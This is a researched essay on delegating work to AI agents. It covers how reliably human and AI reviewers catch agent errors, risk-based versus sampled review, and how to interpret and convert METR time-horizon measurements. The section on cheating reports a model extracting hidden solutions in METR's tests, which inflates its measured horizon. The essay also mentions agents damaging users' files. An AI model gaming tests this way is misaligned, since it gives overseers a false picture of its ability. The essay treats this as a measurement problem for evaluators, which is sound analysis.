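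Reviewers of other kinds of work also miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web. They recognised wrong answers between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on how the screen summarised the agent's work, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. Several people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The researchers then built an improved display and tested it on twelve other employees. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much with so few participants. People's average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

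For the market report, the closest comparison is scientific peer review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training helped only a little. If the report's reviewer also caught a third of the errors, the required reliability with the check would rise to 94.5%. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged whether each of 40 agent-written data analyses contained a major mistake. Their agreement was 0.30, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

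Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of dictation software in healthcare, reports that clinicians' editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the clinicians presumably knew what the notes should say, while someone reviewing an agent's research has to find out what is true. Even in clinical notes, omissions may be particularly hard to notice.

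### Fatigue and limited capacity

Reviewers also become less alert over time. In the Python study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come between the visible failure and the hidden fault. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly. The share of faults participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had done. Practice could explain some of that rise, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort and may help.

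Users approve nearly all of an agent's requests for permission, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed software practitioners, warns against interpreting this as trust. The practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Others turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. Since the sample includes only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

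Besides fatigue, *automation bias* can lead to light review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Lijo tested a related effect on an AI reviewer that could look up each figure in a financial brief. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When they gave 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. This result matters to companies that use one model to check another, but it is not evidence about people.

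In GDPval, OpenAI's tests of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one. Lijo calculates that if someone reviews every result, work like this can become at most 3.6 times faster, however good the agent is.

A software company ran into the same limit on human review after its chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half of all changes. The typical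 reviewer commented on around three changes a month throughout, so nearly all the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

The company didn't see an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes. Much of the old review may have caught little, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered faults and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had embraced AI and put no limit on spending on AI tools.

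It made up most of the shortfall with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. How much AI reviewers catch depends on the kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when several reviewers' findings are combined. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to the instruction files that developers write for agents. They raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. The scoring was strict, but the human concerns were often about missing content or whether a rule should exist at all, rather than definite mistakes. AI review can therefore take over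 some of the checking for definite mistakes, but it is a poor replacement for a person who understands the purpose of the work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks, slowing approvals and monitoring for careless ones. A simpler way to protect reviewers' attention is to give them less to review.

### Reviewing everything, a sample or the riskiest cases

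Suppose a company receives 10,000 refund requests a month and its agent gets 3% of them wrong, which makes 300 errors at the prices given earlier. Suppose also that a simple rule, such as flagging large amounts or claims of damage, picks out 10% of the requests and that these contain 60% of the errors.

| What someone reviews | Requests reviewed | Errors that get through | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
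| Nothing | 0 | 300 | $16,000 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 60 | $14,600 |
| A random 5% | 500 | 288 | $15,930 |
| The flagged 10% | 1,000 | 156 | $10,160 |
| The flagged 10% and 500 of the others | 1,500 | about 151 | about $10,400 |

Reviewing every request costs less than reviewing none only if the reviewers catch more than about 70% of the errors. At two minutes per request, the work would take about 333 hours a month, and the evidence on fatigue makes it doubtful that reviewers would still catch 80% of errors by the ten-thousandth request. If they caught 60%, full review would cost $17,450, which is $1,450 more than no review.

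Reviewing the random sample stops only 12 errors. Each randomly chosen review saves the same small amount on average, so if one is worth doing to catch errors, all of them are. A random sample is useful because it shows how often the agent is wrong, which the company needs to know for every calculation in this section.

A sample can easily miss a rare problem. If the agent mishandles every order paid for with a particular gift card, and there are 20 such orders in a month, a random 5% sample has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of including none of them. Since the reviewer also misses a fifth of the errors in the sample, the chance that nobody notices the problem is 0.96²⁰, or 44%. Even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 500 requests, the month could plausibly contain about 75 errors. If one of them were a $50,000 payment, the reviewer would have had a 4% chance of stopping it.

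Reviewing the flagged requests is by far the most efficient option in the table because errors are concentrated there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a similar argument from Microsoft that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) described screening by risk as the only approach claimed to offer both strong security and little fatigue, but reported that no product used it. Claude Code now does something similar with a classifier that decides which commands to block.

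Reviewing only flagged requests depends on the company knowing where the errors are. If the flagged requests contained only 20% of the errors, the cost would rise to $14,720, slightly more than full review. The reviewers would find 48 errors a month instead of 144, which could look like an improvement in the agent. Adding a random sample of the unflagged requests costs about $250 a month more and would reveal that the flags were missing most of the errors.

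*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, also supports combining the two. When the AI flagged every error it was assumed able to detect, 21 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 27 did so by adding ordinary review. When it flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. Ordinary review could still find errors in cases the AI had not flagged. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how well reviewers correct the errors they find.

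Sampling needs many similar jobs, which the library upgrade and the market report don't provide. By Lijo's calculation, a company would need 37 correct reports in a row to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 7.8%, the rate at which unchecked delegation breaks even. At one report a month, that would take more than three years, plus the months needed to find out whether the last forecast was right.

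## Reading a published time horizon

An organisation needs to estimate an agent's success rate to decide whether to delegate a job or check the result. If the job is a monthly market report, the organisation would need years to measure that rate itself. Published time horizons can provide a first estimate because they relate an agent's success rate to task length. METR's are the most widely quoted, and how well they apply to a particular job depends on which tasks METR used, whose working time it measured and what it counted as success.

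### From tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 were software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven were machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes a skilled person 56 minutes, while speeding up a tool for testing trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

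Skilled professionals with about five years' experience then attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow ones than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no attempts to use, so they estimated the time themselves.

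Each agent attempted every task about eight times (METR now uses six attempts). Where a task had a graded score, the agent succeeded if it reached a threshold that represented human performance. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time of a task, and h and β are chosen to best fit the agent's results. The value of h is the 50% time horizon, because the success rate is 1 ÷ 2 when t equals h. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate plotted against the logarithm of human time is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. Doubling the human time from one hour to two therefore lowers the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from ten hours to twenty.

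OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor for o3 was five, its 80% horizon was 22 minutes, and on the same curve it had a 20% chance of completing a task of 550 minutes, or about nine hours.

The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. In METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of the method, Thomas Kwa explains that the curve has too few adjustable values to fit its top and bottom independently. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the agent is no worse at short tasks.

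According to METR's tracking page, a 50% success rate lies somewhere between always completing half of the tasks and completing every task half of the time. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a company uses an agent for one recurring job, the agent might succeed nearly every time or never, and the company can't tell which from the horizon. Retrying doesn't help on tasks that the agent always fails.

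### Growth and its measurement

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Growth has been faster since. Lee lists METR's values as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

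The two values for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes and 3 hours, probably come from different versions of the task collection. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It attributed most of the resulting changes in horizons to the new tasks and random noise. Long tasks are needed because finding the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time requires both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the agent fails.

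The new tasks soon proved too few. The interval for Opus 4.6 was already wide, at 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracking page in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model fails so few tasks, choices in the analysis also affect the estimate more. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes how correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

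The November update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original collection. Longer tasks help measure stronger agents, but it is harder to establish how long they take people. According to Kwa's note, his colleague Tom Cunningham had already pointed out that most of the longer tasks in the earlier collection had no human attempts. If METR systematically misjudged the length of those tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

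The growth rate is still better established than any single model's horizon. An unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all models, which shifts the trend line up without making it much steeper. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, treating the human completion times as uncertain, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between people.

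For planning, uncertainty about the starting horizon can matter more than the growth rate. Suppose a company wants to know when an agent will have a 50% chance of completing a job that takes people 48 hours. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours that doubles every 3.4 months, this would take two doublings, or about seven months. If the starting horizon was really 5 hours, it would take almost a year. If it was 66 hours, Opus 4.6 already had at least a 50% chance in February.

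Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not always take the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, much of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 took less improvement than it appears, but the finding doesn't explain the rapid growth since. It also means that a 2-minute task is not much safer to delegate than a 30-minute one.

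### Whose working time

METR's human times come from people who had never seen the task. Professionals doing their usual work know the code, the customers and what went wrong last time, so they are faster. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could complete in two hours.

How long a task takes can depend heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of changes to METR's own software and also timed people on the same work. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the software. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the staff's times.

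Suppose the invented library upgrade takes 4 hours for an engineer who has worked on the program for years. By the same ratio, a contractor would need 20 to 72 hours, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon would probably fail more than half the time. That ratio comes from few tasks, and upgrading a well-tested program may depend less on background knowledge than METR's internal work did. Even so, a company that compares its own engineers' hours directly with a published horizon will tend to expect too much of the agent.

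Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, makes the horizons too short. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Someone who gives up on a task after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish it, so excluding such attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler calculates that including them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa says they were left out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Even a 47% increase is small next to a factor of 5 to 18.

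METR's contractors failed nearly half of the longer attempts, so an agent that meets the 50% success threshold may be no less reliable than a contractor who is new to the work. Comparing the agent with the deployer's own experienced staff sets a higher standard.

### Common misreadings

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, so it does not mean an agent can work unsupervised for 12 hours. The organisation has to decide separately how long to let the agent run.

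Another mistake is to add up many small jobs and treat the total as one long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. In a long task, later steps depend on what earlier steps revealed, such as finding a fault in a complex system where every repair exposes another problem. By this definition, 10,000 refund requests a month are still five-minute tasks. Their number affects how many errors the company can expect, but not whether they fit within the agent's horizon.

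The horizon also varies with the kind of work. Kwa's note reports that horizons for maths are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen and operating its controls are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The decision about the refund could therefore depend on how the agent uses the company's systems. If it can look up orders and issue payments through direct commands, the work resembles software tasks. If it has to click through the screens of an old payment system, a 12-hour horizon might shrink to between 7 and 18 minutes. A five-minute refund would then be close to the length at which the agent fails half the time. The ratio behind this estimate comes from older models, and visual skills may have improved faster than programming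 since. Even so, the company would need to test the agent on the actual screens before relying on the software figure.

Task length can be a poor guide to a model's success even within software. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a collection of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with real prices. This is a puzzle for METR's method because price should roughly reflect the hours a person would need. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know the reason.

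Kwa also argues that an agent with a horizon of X hours cannot necessarily take over every shorter task. He notes that some jobs, particularly those where errors are serious and hard to detect, need a success rate of at least 98% before automation is worthwhile. The invented refund needs a success rate of 95.2% without a check. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take far more tasks than it has. Doubling the horizon does not double the work an organisation can automate, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and a person will need longer to fix each failure.

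### Work that needs judgement

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs and noticed that agents struggled most when they had no clear feedback on their progress or had to seek out relevant information without being told to. The o1 model abandoned the task too early in 16 of the 32 failed runs. An agent can often recover from a bad line of code because the program crashes and shows an error, but a bad choice of research question may not produce any sign of trouble for weeks.

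In its November update, METR tested judgement more directly. Its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. According to Newsroom America, both tasks are relevant to automating AI research. METR also found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The main open question is how far the gains on checkable tasks carry over to work that requires judgement. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations, said the weak results on open-ended work did not surprise him, and called for much more research.

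These results are still limited evidence about other kinds of judgement. Designing an evaluation that a specialist organisation would want to use is hard, and an agent that fails at it might still judge correctly whether a damaged parcel deserves a refund. If no design is good enough, the test also can't show how close the agents came to succeeding. For the invented market report, though, the published horizon is almost useless. It might be a fair guide to whether the agent can extract the right sales figures, since a computer can score that. But choosing which trends matter resembles the tasks on which the models did badly, and the company won't have feedback on that choice for months.

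### How cheating changes the figure

Before publishing a horizon, METR looks for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the scores. Any cheating they miss counts as success and makes the horizon too long.

Even when reviewers find the cheating, they have to decide how to count it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that extracted hidden solutions in METR's tests, has a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if every cheating run counts as a failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if they all count as successes. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 3.4 months, that much progress would take well over a year.

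For an organisation that wants the work done, a run in which the model cheats is a failed run, so 11.3 hours is the most relevant figure. It may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if there had been no loophole. Leaving out the cheating runs, which gives 71 hours, is fair only if the model cheated about equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs are on easier tasks and 71 hours is too high. Both higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considered its measurements reliable in May. The model may also cheat more or less often in a company's own systems, which have different loopholes and checks.

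### Are the tasks realistic enough?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Much of his case rests on differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself acknowledges. A computer has to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few heavily penalise a mistake. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people close to METR. He thinks the 80% horizons are easy to overinterpret too, since they come from the same tasks.

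METR has answered such criticisms in its papers and notes, though without naming Witkin. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Kwa replies to criticism of the human times that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even considerable timing errors would hardly affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's results support him, except that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and the available data don't show whether it did.

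These answers support the growth rate much better than the horizon of a particular agent. Kwa himself says it is hard to make automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, because AI companies can train their models on similar tasks. Companies' figures for their own work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on Google's internal tasks at about nine minutes.

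Witkin's objection to the tasks is more serious for a deployer than for a forecaster. A forecaster may need only a reliable growth rate, but a deployer deciding what an agent may do this month needs to know the horizon's current length. The objection applies unequally to the three invented jobs. The library upgrade is well-defined software work with automatic tests, much like METR's tasks, so a published horizon is reasonable evidence about it once the company has allowed for its engineers' familiarity with the code. The refund differs from METR's tasks in the respect Witkin mentions, the penalty for mistakes. In most of METR's tasks, an agent can try something else when its first attempt fails, but it can't take back a payment that a customer has already received.

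### Before relying on a published figure

- What kind of work did the tasks involve? A horizon from software tasks may be many times too long for work on screens or with people.
- Whose time does the horizon refer to? If it is a newcomer's, find out how long the job would take a newcomer before comparing.
- Is it a 50% or an 80% horizon, and what success rate does the job need?
- How wide is the interval, and did the collection contain enough tasks that the agent failed? Be wary of any value close to or beyond the longest tasks.
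- How did the evaluators look for cheating, and how did they count it?
- Which model, surrounding software and version of the tasks produced the figure? METR adjusts the software on a separate set of practice tasks and limits how much text the agent may process, so the same model could do better or worse in a company's own setup.
- Is there a figure for the current model at all? METR does not test every release; in May 2026 it had none for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

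## Converting a 50% horizon to the reliability a job needs

Published horizons mostly refer to a 50% success rate, and few jobs are worth delegating to an agent that fails half the time. The invented refund, for example, needs 95.2% without a check. A deployer therefore has to convert the published figure into the task length at which the agent succeeds as often as the job requires. The conversion depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Researchers have fitted several curves to this decline, and for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, three common ones give 99% horizons ranging from 50 seconds to 14 minutes.

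### Three formulas

The simplest conversion comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, who assumed that the hazard rate stays constant over the human time of a task. If that rate is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt), as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Write T₅₀ for the 50% horizon, Tₚ for the horizon at success rate p, and ln for the natural logarithm. Setting the chance to 0.5 at T₅₀ fixes λ, and then:

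Tₚ = T₅₀ × (ln p ÷ ln 0.5)

A Weibull curve lets the hazard rate change during the task. The chance of completing a task is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the overall scale of task lengths. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Taking logarithms at both success rates and dividing one by the other removes s:

Tₚ = T₅₀ × (ln p ÷ ln 0.5)^(1/k)

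METR's curve is log-logistic. Setting its success rate, 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ T₅₀)^β), equal to p and solving for t gives:

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β)

The table applies the formulas to an invented agent with a 16-hour horizon and realistic values of k (0.6) and β (0.8). For AI agents, 0.6 is a common estimate of k. With β = 0.8, the 80% horizon is 5.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon, within the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found.

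| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 hours | 51 hours | 63 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 3 minutes |

For the 80% row, ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 is 0.322, and 0.322 × 16 is 5.2 hours. Raising 0.322 to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.151, and 0.151 × 16 is 2.4 hours. In the log-logistic formula, 0.2 ÷ 0.8 is 0.25. Raising that to the power 1/0.8 gives 0.177, and 0.177 × 16 is 2.8 hours.

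Below 50% reliability, the order reverses and the flatter curves allow longer tasks. The agent has a 25% chance of completing a 32-hour task if its hazard is constant, but on the flatter curves it has the same chance at 51 or 63 hours. Someone who can check results easily and accurately, and can tolerate frequent failures, would therefore prefer a flatter curve, while someone who needs 95% reliability would not.

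### Why the curves part at high reliability

All three curves start from the 50% horizon of 16 hours, so they all pass through that point. The Weibull and log-logistic curves in the example are also almost equally steep there. The Weibull success rate falls from 63% at 8 hours to 35% at 32 hours, and the log-logistic rate falls from 64% to 36%. The constant-hazard curve is steeper, falling from 71% to 25% over the same range.

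Far below the 50% horizon, the failure rate is roughly proportional to t, the task length, on the constant-hazard curve, to t^0.8 on the log-logistic curve and to t^0.6 on the Weibull curve. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore requires tasks about 10 times shorter on the constant-hazard curve, 18 times shorter on the log-logistic curve and 46 times shorter on the Weibull curve. Going from 90% to 99% reliability takes one such cut and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another, so the task lengths the curves predict differ by a larger factor each time.

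Even when the 80% horizon is also known, the two curves can give different 99% horizons. If k is 0.65 instead of 0.6, the Weibull curve has the same 80% horizon as the log-logistic curve, 2.8 hours, but its 99% horizon is 1.5 minutes, half the log-logistic figure.

The available data don't clearly favour one curve. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting success rates. For each model, it left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and used it to predict the omitted results. A log-logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted best. The Weibull curve and METR's usual log-logistic curve were slightly worse, and about as good as each other.

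The choice of curve also affects how long a deployer should expect to wait for reliable agents. Assuming a constant hazard and horizons that double every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If horizons double every 3.4 months instead, the wait is about 21 months with constant hazard, 28 months on the log-logistic curve in the example and 35 months on the Weibull curve. These waits assume that k and β stay the same while the horizon grows.

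### Chains of steps

If a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, then the job succeeds with probability p^n. Ord thought something like this probably explained why constant hazard fitted METR's data. Under constant hazard, the chance of success doesn't depend on how finely the work is divided. The 16-hour agent has a 95.8% chance of getting through any one hour, and 0.958¹⁶ is 50%. Dividing the same job into 96 ten-minute steps, each with a 99.3% chance of success, also gives 50%. To complete the job 99% of the time, the agent would have to reduce its failure rate from 4.2% to 0.06% per hour of human time.

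This multiplication gives the wrong answer on the other two curves. The log-logistic curve gives a 90% success rate on one-hour tasks, and multiplying sixteen of those rates gives 19%, but the curve gives 50% at 16 hours. For the Weibull curve, the product is 12%. If either curve is right, a deployer who tested an agent on one-hour tasks and multiplied would be far too pessimistic about a 16-hour job. The one-hour average may include some tasks of a kind the agent can't do, and the hours of a long job are not random draws from that collection.

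An agent that recovers from mistakes can still follow the p^n rule, with a higher p. If the constant-hazard agent notices and repairs three quarters of its mistakes before they do any harm, its hourly failure rate falls from 4.2% to 1.1%, and it completes a 16-hour job 84% of the time.

The rule fails when the chance of recovery depends on how far into the job the agent is, or when mistakes share a cause. For example, an end-to-end test in the last hour might expose mistakes from all the earlier hours, so success depends mostly on whether the agent can fix what the test finds. The hazard falls over time if most of the risk lies in choosing an approach at the start, and rises if an unnoticed early mistake confuses the agent later. An agent that misunderstands the instructions may fail at every step for the same reason, so treating the steps as independent is wrong.

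People seem to fit the constant-hazard rule less well than agents do. In METR's data, human attempts at 90-minute tasks succeeded about half the time, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but pointed out that a mixture of people with different abilities could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

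### The dispute over falling hazard

In 2025 Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six models and judged that they fitted about as well overall as the log-logistic curves, even though an exponential curve has one adjustable value instead of two. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal comparison. Gus Hamilton provided one in January 2026 by fitting Weibull curves to the same data, and he estimated the shape parameter k to be below 1 for every model.

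Ord then gave up the half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an additional adjustable value always fits at least as well. The agents' values of k clustered around 0.6, while the value for people was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

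Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low k would explain this, but Hamilton's estimate of k for the model was about the same as for other agents. Ord reported that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, and that the Weibull 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic one. In the 16-hour example it is about a quarter, because the ratio depends on k and β. He slightly preferred the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

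Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the Weibull fits can't support Ord's new conclusion either. A success curve compares different tasks, so it can flatten because the tasks differ in difficulty, even if the hazard stays constant within each one.

Suppose half of all tasks, whatever their length, carry a 2% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 50% risk. The average success rate is then 74% on one-hour tasks, 43.8% on seven-hour tasks and 42.7% on eight-hour tasks. Each task's hourly risk is constant, but almost all the successes at seven and eight hours are on the easier kind of task. If these figures were read as one agent's progress through a single task, the risk would therefore appear to fall from 26% in the first hour to 2.4% in the eighth. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

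Zhao proved that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less. The proof also covers hazards that change. If the hazard within every task follows a Weibull shape with the same k, and tasks differ only by a factor that makes them easier or harder, any k of at least β can produce a log-logistic curve. With β = 0.8, as in the example, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and the success curve would be identical.

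The same holds for Weibull fits, so Hamilton's estimates of k, around 0.6, show only that k within tasks is at least that high. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards but differed in difficulty, a Weibull fit to the results gave a k of 0.53, which would have looked like clear evidence of a falling hazard.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and reports having checked it. But the proofs about the curve are short and follow from long-established statistical results, and the two-group example is enough to show the basic problem.

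### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task can help separate the two explanations. The runs will usually all succeed or all fail if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, but results will often be mixed if the tasks are much alike and failure is mostly bad luck. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found that in 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, every run had the same result. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and the fitted curve gave each task's true success rate.

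Zhao used this agreement to estimate k. If an agent completes a task with probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's difficulty factor, it succeeds on two independent runs with the square of that probability, e^(−2Z(t/s)^k). This equals its chance of succeeding once on a task with the same Z that is 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), the agent is therefore as likely to complete an 8-hour task twice as a 16-hour task once. The equivalent single task is longer than 16 hours if the hazard falls during the task, and shorter if it rises.

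At the 16-hour horizon in the example, with β = 0.8, two runs would both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. The first two figures are so close that telling them apart would take a lot of data.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose hazard clearly fell as a task went on. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older task collection, including o3 and GPT-5. The result was less stable in the newer collection, where nine of the ten strongest models appeared to have rising hazards in the main analysis, but none clearly did when Zhao used only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts.

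These estimates depend on several assumptions that nobody can confirm from the data:

- Runs of the same task are independent. A server fault that spoils several runs at once makes them agree, which looks like a rising hazard. Zhao reduced this risk by also comparing only runs started at different times.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- METR's choice of which tasks to run again does not distort that mix.
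- The success curve across tasks is log-logistic.
- A two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer task.

Any conclusion about what happens during a task depends on the last assumption. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so a k above 1 might only mean that, across tasks, difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task and inserting errors to see whether they recover.

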